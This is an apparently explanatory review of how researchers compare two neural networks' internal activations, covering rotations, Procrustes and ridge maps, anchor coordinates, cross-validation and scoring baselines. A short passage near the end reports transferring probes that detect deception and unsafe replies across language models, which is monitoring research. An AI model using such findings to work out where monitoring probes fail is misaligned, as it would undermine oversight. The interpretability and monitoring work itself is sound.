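# Testing whether two neural networks share internal structure

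## The question and what would count as an answer

Researchers want to know whether two neural networks that do similar jobs also organise information in similar ways internally. One common method is to record both networks' internal states on the same inputs, fit a map that predicts one network's states from the other's, and test the map on inputs not used to fit it. Such maps often predict well, but it is harder to say what a good prediction implies, because "similar" can mean several things, some much stronger than others.

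### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Each position in the list is a unit, or coordinate, and the number of positions is the layer's width. Running N inputs through a layer of width D and stacking the activations gives a table with N rows and D columns. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) call this table the network's representation of those inputs. Most comparisons start from two such tables, with rows for the same inputs in the same order.

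Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a simple sum: the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

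h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each block only adds to the stream, so a later block can erase something only by adding its negative. The stream has the same width at every layer of a model, but its width differs between models. It is 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), so coordinate 4,000 of the Llama model's stream has no counterpart in the Qwen model's.

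### Why coordinate 17 has no fixed meaning

Both networks have a coordinate 17 in their residual stream, but there is no reason for it to mean the same thing in each. Every block reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. Someone could therefore rotate the stream, replacing each coordinate with a fixed mixture of all the coordinates that preserves lengths and angles, and adjust every matrix that touches the stream to compensate. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the numbers in its stream would change. Training starts from random weights, and the architecture does not favour one of these versions over another.

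Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, carried out this operation on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced the usual normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike (a form of RMSNorm), then applied a random rotation to every matrix. The test loss, about 3.02 beforehand, changed by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, restates a theorem that the symmetry is exact for transformers with RMSNorm.

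Trained models do show some preference for particular coordinates. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were equivalent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates weight by weight. That would explain why some coordinates are unusual, but not why they would carry the same information in two models. Inside an MLP, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, and Barez and colleagues treat single units there as meaningful axes. It also matters whether one model was derived from the other, since a coordinate may well keep its meaning through further training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* takes a classifier built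 on one model's activations and applies it, unchanged, to models derived from that one by further training.

Models from separate training runs have no such link. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model of width 512, that differ only in their random seeds. McCann fitted the best rotation from one copy's activations to another's and measured how far that rotation was from no rotation. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation would give about 32.00. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, on one copy. On another copy's deeper layers, it reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would. Once McCann applied the fitted rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of their variance, depending on the layer.

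### Levels of sameness

So two networks can look completely different when compared number by number and still be the same in a sense that matters. We have to choose how much difference to ignore. A small example with three inputs, P, Q and R, and four networks of width two shows what each choice involves.

| Network | P | Q | R | Distance P to Q | Distance P to R | Nearest to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
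| A | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (4, 2) | 2 | 3 | Q |
| B | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 4) | 2 | 3 | Q |
| C | (−1, 2) | (−2.6, 3.2) | (0.8, 4.4) | 2 | 3 | Q |
| D | (5, 3) | (9, 7) | (8, 0) | 5.7 | 4.2 | R |

Networks A and B have the same two units in opposite orders. Because the numbering of units is arbitrary, almost everyone counts the networks as equivalent.

C is A after a rotation. If A's units are x and y, then C's are 0.6x − 0.8y and 0.8x + 0.6y. A's first unit gives P and Q the same value, and neither of C's units does that, so the units do not match. All the distances and angles between inputs survive, however. (In this literature "the same up to a rotation" usually allows mirror images as well.)

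D is the same as A only up to a linear map. Its units are u = x + 2y and v = 2y − x, so A's units can be recovered exactly as x = (u − v)/2 and y = (u + v)/4. Each network is perfectly predictable from the other, but the input nearest to P is Q in A and R in D, a change that no rotation could produce.

Networks with matching units are also the same up to a rotation, and networks that are the same up to a rotation are also the same up to a linear map. Researchers disagree about which standard to use. Klabunde and colleagues report an argument for ignoring any invertible linear map, because the next linear layer could undo it and the network's overall behaviour need not change. Others object that training is sensitive to such maps, so ignoring them hides differences that matter in practice. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for the stricter standard of sameness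 up to a rotation, which already allows for any reordering of units.

Another approach ignores the coordinates and compares which inputs each network places close together and which far apart. It works even when the widths differ. If every distance agreed exactly, the two sets of activations could differ only by a rotation and a shift, so in practice researchers settle for a rougher match, such as shared nearest neighbours. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) gives an example from 2,048 internet texts. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, models from different companies, agreed on 7 of the 10 nearest neighbours. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the agreement may rest on something superficial. But layer 30 of the Llama model had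 an entirely different set of neighbours for the same text, and 6 of those 10 matched layer 40 of Gemma. This rougher agreement does not fit neatly into the nested order, because it can fail where a perfect linear map exists, as with A and D, and can hold where no linear map fits well.

None of this covers how a network uses its activations. Imagine two networks that both have exactly the activations of A, where the next layer of one uses only the first unit and the next layer of the other uses only the second. Every comparison of activations would give a perfect score, but adding 1 to the first unit would change the output of only one network. The first unit has a different causal role in each, and only an intervention reveals this. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) centres on this distinction, separating the activity that affects behaviour from the activity that does not. *Tracking Equivalent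 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes it in its definitions, where similarity of representations means that each set can be linearly transformed into the other, while causal agreement requires a mapping between graphs of what depends on what.

The gap between activations and causal role also appears in trained networks. McCann trained five copies of a tiny transformer (about 104,000 parameters) to track nested brackets. After a rotation, a sparse autoencoder from one copy worked almost as well on the others as on its own network, and behaviour was also nearly identical. McCann then used the first copy to predict how much disabling each of ten components would affect the others. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.69, well below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance. A correlation across only ten components is imprecise, and imperfect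 pairing of components between copies could explain part of the shortfall. Even so, the near-perfect match in activations left much about the networks' internal mechanisms undetermined.

### Why people ask

Part of the interest is theoretical. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different goals, or on images rather than text. They argued that fewer representations work for a network that must handle more tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions.

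Huh and colleagues compared how networks relate inputs to one another, measuring similarity by the share of nearest neighbours two networks have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a broad set of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, the language models that were better at predicting text also resembled the vision models more closely. The scores in that comparison reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, however, and Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also noted that their mathematical argument holds strictly only where pictures and text carry the same information, which is not always the case.

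Two later papers, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), have reopened the question of what, if anything, converges. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence that networks' representations converge as fragile, and consider it better established that networks arrive at similar algorithms.

The question also has a practical motive. People who audit language models use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from an activation, and steering directions, which are vectors they add to an activation to change what the model does. Building these for every new model is laborious. A direction from one model cannot be used directly in another because their widths and coordinates differ, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, but a fitted map might carry it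 across. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such a map to move directions that change the language of a model's replies between two sizes of Gemma, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), a map fitted on ordinary questions carried over 54% of the effect of a direction that makes models refuse requests, and 102% when the fitting data included prompts from the task itself. That may be enough for someone who only wants a working tool, but it does not show that the two models represent refusal in the same way.

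### Held-out data, folds and shuffled pairs

A flexible enough map can fit almost anything. If the map in the example above could also add a constant, it could send A's three points to any other three points. Researchers therefore score a map on held-out data, meaning inputs, groups of inputs or subjects not used to fit it. A high score on the fitting data alone may only reflect overfitting.

Data are often scarce, so researchers divide them into parts called folds. They hold out each fold once and fit on the rest, which gives one score per fold. Any choice that depends on the data must be made using only the fitting portion, so it can differ from fold to fold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* selected the best layer of a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and the result was a layer between 17 and 19 for seven folds and layer 27 for one.

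A score also needs a baseline. For a permutation null, researchers shuffle the pairing between the two networks, so that the first network's activation for one input is paired with the second network's activation for a different input, and recompute the score. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect when the pairing carries no information.

### What follows from a good prediction

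*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measuring how similar two systems' representations are from bridging them, which means bringing them into a common space. Here, a bridge is a map fitted from a source model's activations to a target model's, or to a space common to both. If a bridge predicts held-out activations better than shuffled pairs would allow, the two networks have a shared predictive signal. This is information present in both that lets a researcher predict one network's activations from the other's, wherever the information came from and whether or not either network uses it. Shared structure is a stronger claim, that the networks organise information in the same way. The claim must specify a level, such as relations among inputs or causal role, because A and D would pass any test of linear prediction and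 still differ in which input is closest to P. The question is at which levels a successful bridge gives any reason to believe that structure is shared, and what further evidence the other levels need.

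## Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Fitting a bridge starts from two tables of activations. The source model's table, X, has N rows and D_s columns, and the target model's table, Y, has N rows and D_t columns. Most methods first subtract each column's mean, which removes any constant shift between the models, and the formulas below assume this has been done. Before fitting, the researcher has to decide what counts as the same input and which layers to compare.

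### Pairing inputs

Two language models often split the same text into different tokens, so the fifth vector in one may cover different letters from the fifth vector in the other. The simplest remedy is to keep one vector per prompt. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vector of the last token, the only one with access to the whole prompt, since each token in these models receives information only from earlier ones.

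Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, average over all tokens instead. They compared four small transformers with Mamba, a model that replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. In every transformer, at least one way of picking a single token gave vectors that varied almost entirely along one axis, and averaging avoided this. But for Mamba, the last token separated the types of text better than the average did, so using the same rule for every model can put one at a disadvantage.

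Another remedy is to match strings. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, started from the 40,000 most frequent English words and kept 13,369 that each of five tokenizers encodes as a single token. For each word, they map the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, rather than the word's activation, but the fitting methods are the same. If both models accept the same token sequence, every position in every text can serve as a row, which is how *NinaXander* (2026) pairs two models of width 4,096. This gives far more rows, although neighbouring positions in a text are not independent.

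Rescaling also affects the result. *NinaXander* divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, while *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* scales every activation to length one. Dividing coordinates by different amounts stretches the space, so two models' activations may differ only by a rotation after standardising but not before.

### Pairing layers

Models also differ in depth, so researchers usually match layers by relative depth. They pair target layer l with source layer l × L_s / L_t, rounded down, where L_s and L_t are the numbers of layers in the source and target. With a 28-layer source and a 16-layer target, this pairs target layer 8 with source layer 14. Matching layers by their distance from the output would instead pair it with source layer 20.

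Some researchers choose the layer by measuring agreement between the models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* takes the layer with the highest average correlation under SVCCA, a method that reduces each table of activations to its main directions and then finds the most correlated combinations of them. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, pick the depth at which different models' directions for the same behaviour agree best. A layer picked for its agreement will look better than a typical one, so the choice is part of the fitting.

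Sudakov and colleagues learn the pairing of layers along with the map. For each input, their network gives every target layer a set of weights over all the source layers, mixes the source activations by those weights, and applies one map shared by all layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven models, the weights roughly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of source layers. Some of this spread is unsurprising, because neighbouring layers of a residual stream hold much of the same content and the weights can shift between them with little effect on the result. Between models of similar size, the mapped activation was closest to the right target 83% of the time, compared with 73% when they fixed the pairing by relative depth and trained the rest in the same way.

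Layer depth also affects how to interpret a match. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), linear maps preserved performance only at the last one or two layers and worked best when the tokenizers were compatible. The paper therefore attributes the match to the models' similar outputs and does not count it as evidence of shared reasoning.

### Matching single units

The strictest bridge pairs each unit of one model with one unit of the other. For models of equal width, this means finding the ordering π of the target's units that maximises

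Σ_j |corr(x_j, y_π(j))|,

where x_j is column j of X, the values of unit j across all inputs. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) does this for features of multimodal models with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall assignment without trying every ordering. A pure reordering preserves all distances and angles, and each unit's values too. (The absolute correlation is more lenient, since it ignores a unit's sign and scale.) Success would mean that single units carry the same information in both models, as in networks A and B of the earlier example.

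If the widths differ, soft matching matches each unit to several partners. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) defines the matching as the set of non-negative weights P_kl that minimises Σ P_kl ‖x_k − y_l‖², where each source unit's weights must add up to 1/D_s and each target unit's to 1/D_t. With equal widths, the best solution is again one-to-one.

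Two equivalent models can fail this test completely on residual-stream coordinates, so it makes more sense for MLP units or sparse autoencoder features.

### Rotations: orthogonal Procrustes

The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation R (mirror images allowed) that minimises

‖XR − Y‖²,

the sum of squared differences over all entries. For equal widths, this expands to ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms do not depend on R, so the best rotation is the one with the largest trace. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations in the same broad sense and Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Decomposing XᵀY this way gives the solution directly:

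R = UVᵀ.

The trace then equals the sum of the singular values, and no rotation can exceed that.

Here is a case small enough to work by hand, with four inputs and two models of width two.

| Input | Source | Target | Source after the fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

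Each entry of XᵀY is the sum, over the inputs, of one source unit's activation times one target unit's activation. Source unit 1 with target unit 2 gives 2×3 + (−2)×(−3) = 12. Source unit 2 with target unit 1 gives 1×(−1) + (−1)×1 = −2. The other two entries are zero, so XᵀY has rows (0, 12) and (−2, 0). One singular value decomposition has U equal to the identity, singular values 12 and 2, and Vᵀ with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Because U is the identity, R = UVᵀ equals Vᵀ, a quarter-turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a).

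The quarter-turn reproduces inputs 3 and 4 exactly and falls short by 1 on each of the others. The squared error is 2, out of a total of 20 in the target, so the rotation accounts for 90% of the target's variation. Rotations preserve all distances and angles, so none can do better on this target, which stretches one axis by half. It also follows that if a rotation fits well, the two models arrange the inputs in nearly the same shape.

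When the two models have different widths, Gabriel and colleagues reduce each to the same number of main directions by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) pads the narrower table with zeros, which discards nothing. Murphy and Brostow apply the decomposition directly to the unequal tables, and their map then acts as a rotation only on the directions it pairs up. Both their method and PCA preserve distances only within the retained directions.

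### More than two models

With five models, a separate map for every ordered pair means 20 maps, and using one model as the common target gives it a special status. Generalized Procrustes Analysis avoids both problems. It finds one rotation R_m per model and a consensus table G that together minimise

Σ_m ‖X_m R_m − G‖²,

where G is the average of the rotated tables. The procedure alternates between rotating each table towards the current G, by ordinary Procrustes, and recomputing the average. Gabriel and colleagues stop when the total changes by less than 10⁻⁸. They start from the first model's table, but that table then turns towards the moving average like the rest, so no model is the reference. The maps have to be rotations, or some other constraint has to take their place, since unrestricted linear maps could bring the error to zero by shrinking every table to nothing.

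To go from model a to model b, one applies R_a and then the inverse of R_b. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva et al., 2026) points out that translating through a third model then gives the same result as translating directly, which separately fitted maps do not guarantee. The maps preserve distances and angles within each model, and a successful alignment would mean that all the models approximate a single arrangement of the inputs.

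When several models are mapped into a shared space, a good result for one pair is not evidence about that pair alone. Achara and colleagues trained two image models on very different views of the data, and a direct rotation between them worked poorly. Translation between the two improved steadily as they added more models to the shared space, so part of the correspondence came from the added models.

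### Ridge regression and low-rank maps

Ridge regression allows any linear map W but penalises large entries. It minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* chooses the penalty λ from eleven values between 0.001 and 100 by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training prompts. With λ = 0 in the example above, W maps (a, b) to (−b, 1.5a) and reproduces the target exactly, including the stretch.

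The penalty shrinks the map more along directions where the inputs vary less. If the inputs' squared values along one main direction of X add up to s, ridge multiplies that direction's contribution by s/(s + λ). In the example, s is 8 for the first source unit and 2 for the second, so λ = 2 multiplies the first unit's contribution by 0.8 and the second's by 0.5. A direction along which the fitting inputs never vary maps to zero. A ridge map can therefore miss a real correspondence because the prompts produced too little variation along the relevant directions.

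The map does not generally preserve distances or angles, though points on a line stay on a line. It succeeds when a weighted sum of source units predicts each target unit, which can happen even when the networks differ in shape as much as A and D in the earlier example.

Ridge regression with a large penalty λ and Procrustes both build their maps from XᵀY. As λ grows, the ridge map W approaches XᵀY/λ, while the Procrustes rotation is XᵀY with all its singular values set to 1. The strongest shared directions therefore dominate the ridge map when λ is large, whereas Procrustes gives every paired direction the same weight.

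A low-rank map is a linear map that can be written as W = BC, where B has r columns and C has r rows, so it discards everything outside r directions of the source. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) uses such maps alongside rotations to approximate the step from one layer to the next within a single model. If a low-rank map succeeded between two models, that would show that r directions are enough to carry the shared predictive signal, but not that the remaining directions correspond or that distances agree.

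### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Another approach avoids fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced it by choosing a set of reference inputs, or anchors, and replacing each activation e(x) with its similarities to the anchors' activations in the same model:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k))).

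Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With 300 anchors, every model represents an input as 300 numbers, whatever the model's width, and the 17th number is always the input's similarity to anchor 17.

In the earlier example, with P and Q as anchors, input R has coordinates (0.80, 0.65) in both network A and network C, which is A after a rotation. In D, which is A after a stretching linear map, the coordinates are (0.86, 0.79). Rotations, reflections and overall rescaling leave the coordinates unchanged, and the lengths of individual activations don't affect them. A constant shift changes them, so Kim and Han subtract the anchors' mean first.

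Moschella and colleagues assume that the angles between vectors stay the same from one training run to another. They tested this on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data, using 300 random anchors and about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 in the original coordinates to 0.86 in anchor coordinates.

As with a rotation, agreement in anchor coordinates is evidence that two models' activations have a similar shape, but only along directions the anchors cover. Kim and Han applied the method to directions for ten behaviours in language models, using 300 anchor prompts. The directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models had an average cosine of 0.79 with one another, but Gemma's averaged 0.19 with theirs. Those figures come from layers picked for high agreement, so the gap between Gemma and the rest is more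 informative than the 0.79. A researcher can also convert anchor coordinates back into an approximate direction in a particular model and use it to steer that model.

### How much each map can adjust

The maps differ greatly in their number of free parameters. For example, the source could be Gemma-2-2B, with a width of 2,304, and the target Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a width of 1,536.

| Map | Adjustable numbers | Calculation |
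|---|---|---|
| Anchor coordinates | 0 | no fit |
| Rotation in 100 dimensions | 4,950 | 100 × 99 / 2 |
| Linear map of rank 100 | 374,000 | 100 × (2,304 + 1,536 − 100) |
| Full linear map | 3,538,944 | 2,304 × 1,536 |

The datasets are usually small by comparison. Gabriel and colleagues fit each map on 128 short texts, Sudakov and colleagues use about 1,030 conversations, and *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* uses 600 to 5,400 prompts. At the upper end, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, record 10,000 activation patterns from image models and fit their maps on 8,000.

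With 128 inputs and a source of width 2,048, an unpenalised linear map can almost always reproduce the target activations exactly, even if the pairing is shuffled, so its fit on those inputs is not evidence that the models share structure. A rotation in 100 dimensions has only 4,950 adjustable numbers to match 12,800 target values, so it will generally fail if the models do not correspond. PCA is also fitted to the data, but separately for each model, so it cannot be tuned to improve the match. For ridge regression, the raw count of 3.5 million adjustable numbers overstates the freedom, because the penalty constrains most of them.

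### Mapping in both directions

A good map from source to target may show only that the source contains the target's information. Suppose network E has just one unit, a copy of network A's first. A predicts E perfectly, but no map from E recovers A's second unit. This kind of asymmetry is to be expected between large and small language models, and *Ventriloquist LLMs* reports that transfer works better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. A rotation between tables of equal width has exactly the same squared error in both directions, so its fit can't show this asymmetry.

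Thobani and colleagues, who compare image models with brains, give a more general argument for fitting maps in both directions. They propose relating a model to a brain with the same kind of map that relates one animal's brain to another's. Either animal in a pair can be the source or the target, so a model that resembles a member of the population should map well both ways. A one-way test from model to brain cannot detect features that the model has and the brain lacks.

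In their data, linear maps from several image models to human brain scans gave the models similar scores, but maps from the scans to the models gave them widely different scores. They note that recording only some of the neurons may distort the brain-to-model maps. Researchers comparing two language models don't have this problem because they can record every unit.

Networks of different shape can still have good maps in both directions, as with A and D. If the two maps come from separate regressions, applying one and then the other may not return the original activation.

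### Why flexibility weakens the evidence, and why rigidity can mislead

Thobani and colleagues call one class of maps stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. Reorderings, rotations and linear maps are nested in that order, so they run from strict to flexible. A more flexible map can succeed between networks that differ in more ways, so we learn less from its success about how the networks are related. In the extreme case, the map could itself be a deep network. If the source's activations still contained all the information in the input, such a map could recover the input and compute the target's activations from it. Its success would then show only that the source had not discarded any of that information.

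The gap between a strict map's score and a flexible one's is often more informative than either score alone. Murphy and Brostow tested maps across 56 ordered pairs of language models, judging them by how the mapped directions shifted the target model's word probabilities. A rotation achieved 92% of ridge regression's score. Rescaling each model's main directions before and after the rotation closed most of the remaining gap, so in that setting the extra freedom of a linear map went mostly into stretching axes.

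A map can also be too rigid to find a correspondence that exists. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) reports that one-to-one matching between two image networks paired 25% to 50% of units with a unit other than their most correlated one, because the best overall assignment didn't include every unit's best match. Networks can also spread the same features over their units differently, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that unit-by-unit scores miss such matches. Rotations can be too rigid as well. In the middle layers of their five models, Gabriel and colleagues found that linear maps identified the matching text far more often than rotations in 100 dimensions did, even with only 128 texts to fit on.

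Even linear maps can fail for a reason unrelated to what the networks have learned. Thobani and colleagues compared copies of an image network that differed only in their random seeds. Linear maps predicted one copy's activations from another's accurately when the activations were taken before each layer's nonlinear function, but only moderately well when they were taken after it. When the researchers undid the nonlinear function, fitted a linear map and reapplied the function, the predictions were about as accurate as those of a seven-layer network used as the map. This tailored map also distinguished matching layers from non-matching ones better than either soft matching or the seven-layer network. They conclude that a stricter method is not always better at identifying the right mechanism, because a method has to recognise true matches as well as reject false ones. This does not refute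 the argument for strict maps, which concerns what a success implies, but it does mean that a strict map's failure is weak evidence that nothing is shared.

Theory does not settle which class of map is right for language models. Murphy and Brostow show that the symmetry of transformers with RMSNorm covers rotations and overall rescaling but no other linear change, because the normalisation divides by the vector's length. Angles within one model are therefore not arbitrary. But this constrains each model separately. The training objective, next-token prediction, fixes representations only up to an invertible linear map, so the representations of two separately trained models may differ by more than a rotation.

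Following the approach of Thobani and colleagues, one could find the strictest class of maps that works between networks already known to correspond, such as copies trained from different seeds, and then apply that class to the pair in question. But models from different companies probably differ more than copies of one model do, so a class chosen this way may still be too strict for comparing them.

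## Testing the map on inputs it has not seen

A researcher first fits the map f on training pairs (x, y), where x is the source model's activation for an input and y is the target model's activation for the same input. For each held-out input, the map then predicts the target activation from the source activation alone, ŷ = f(x), and a score measures how close ŷ is to the actual y. Cross-validation repeats this with each fold held out in turn and averages the scores.

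The test is meant to estimate how well the map would do on new inputs. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) defines this as the expected error on a new pair from the same distribution. The average error on held-out pairs is an unbiased estimate of this if the pairs are drawn independently from that distribution and did not influence the fitted map, but either condition can fail in practice.

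### What to hold out

The simplest choice is to hold out random items. If the items are separate short texts, this tests whether the map works on other texts of the same sort. If they come in groups, such as the sentences of one passage, a random split puts members of the same group in both the fitting and held-out sets, which makes the test too easy.

The clearest demonstration comes from brain recordings. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed data from people who read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner took one image per sentence. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the sentences say, and earlier studies of these data had split the sentences at random between training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues built non-linguistic features that encoded only which passage a scan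 came from and how close in time it was to the others. Under random splits, these features predicted the scans better than the activations of GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed. Across layers, the scores under the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

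*LITcoder* (2025), a software library for comparisons of this kind, shows the same inflation in scans of people listening to stories. Holding out continuous blocks of time lowered the scores, and discarding the samples next to each boundary lowered them further. Language models have no slow drift between scans, but neighbouring tokens in a document share a topic and most of their context. It therefore makes sense to hold out whole documents when the rows of the tables are token positions.

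Holding out a whole topic or kind of text is a stricter test of a map. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted linear maps between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on 12,800 neutral texts made from Wikipedia sentences. On further neutral text, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations. On text unlike the training data, in this case answers to trick questions and Yelp reviews, they explained only 13% to 47%.

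Brain researchers can also hold out a subject. Testing a map on new sentences read by the same person whose scans were used to fit it does not show whether the map works for anyone else. The counterpart for neural networks is to hold out a model. A bridge's matrix is fitted to the coordinates of two particular models, so it cannot be applied to a third, but a researcher can test whether something expressed in common coordinates carries over to the new model.

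Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, did this with anchor coordinates computed from the activations of all a model's layers joined end to end. They trained a probe on one model, froze it, and applied it to others. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On trivia questions, probes for the correct answer reached an average AUC of 0.90 to 0.94 on three model families not used to train or select them. A probe for whether a half-written maths solution would turn out correct did far worse. It scored 0.52 on one of those new models, GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present, but not in a form the transferred probe could use.

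A test can also hold out two things at once. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the dataset, the maths probe scored 0.705 on school word problems. A probe for unsafe replies scored 0.65 when they trained it on curated prompts and tested it on real conversations, but 0.80 the other way round. *Rift* (2026) moved probes for deception between model families, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.98. It then also changed the method of getting the model to lie, because a probe trained on a single role-play template might have learned only the template's phrasing.

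### Scores, with their floors and ceilings

Explained variance compares the map's error with that of a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where both sums run over the held-out inputs and ȳ is the mean of the target's activations in the training data. A perfect map scores 1, and a map no better than the constant guess scores 0. Scores can be negative, and bad maps often have negative scores on held-out data. Feghhi and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging over locations in the brain, so that noisy locations don't dominate. With that convention even a useless map can average slightly above zero.

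Cosine similarity between the predicted activations ŷ and the target activations y does not depend on the lengths of the two vectors. The retrieval score is the share of held-out inputs for which ŷ is closer to its own y than to the target activations of any other held-out input. A transferred probe is a classifier trained on one model and applied to the other through the map, and researchers report its accuracy or AUC.

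These scores can differ greatly. Suppose the training mean is zero and a target model of width two has the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) on four held-out inputs. One map predicts the first unit perfectly and always gives 0 for the second. Another map predicts the direction of every vector correctly but makes each vector one tenth of the correct length.

| Map | Prediction for (10, 1) | R² | Mean cosine | Retrieval (chance 25%) | AUC for the sign of unit 2 |
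|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit only | (10, 0) | 0.99 | 0.995 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Ten times too short | (1, 0.1) | 0.19 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.0 |

The map has a nearly perfect R² even though it has lost everything about the second unit, because that unit contributes only 1% of the variance. Variance in real activations can be just as concentrated. In the middle layers of the four transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two directions held 98% to 99.8% of the variance, so a map could score very well by getting only those two right.

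The opposite also occurs in practice. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the map from Gemma to Qwen explained only 13% of the variance on the truthfulness texts. A truthfulness probe trained on Qwen and applied to Gemma through that map still kept 88% of the above-chance AUC of Gemma's own probe. A probe uses a single direction, and a map can preserve that direction while getting most of the others wrong. Successful probe transfer is therefore evidence about only one property of the activations.

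None of these numbers means much without a baseline, such as the score on shuffled pairs. For cosine similarity, the baseline is often far above zero. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the activations of all tokens and found cosines of about 1.000 between almost any two words, even random pairs, because the first token's activation was so large that it dominated every average. Leaving out that token removed the problem, and subtracting the mean often helps too. With either fix, the cosine between ŷ and the correct y should still be compared with the cosines between ŷ and incorrect ones.

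In a retrieval test, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of candidates. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small neural networks as maps between three decoder-only language models. The maps retrieved the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases, where chance is 5%. Untrained networks of the same design scored 5% to 15%. These scores are imprecise because the test used only 20 questions, and the 95% interval for a score of 45% ran from 25% to 65%.

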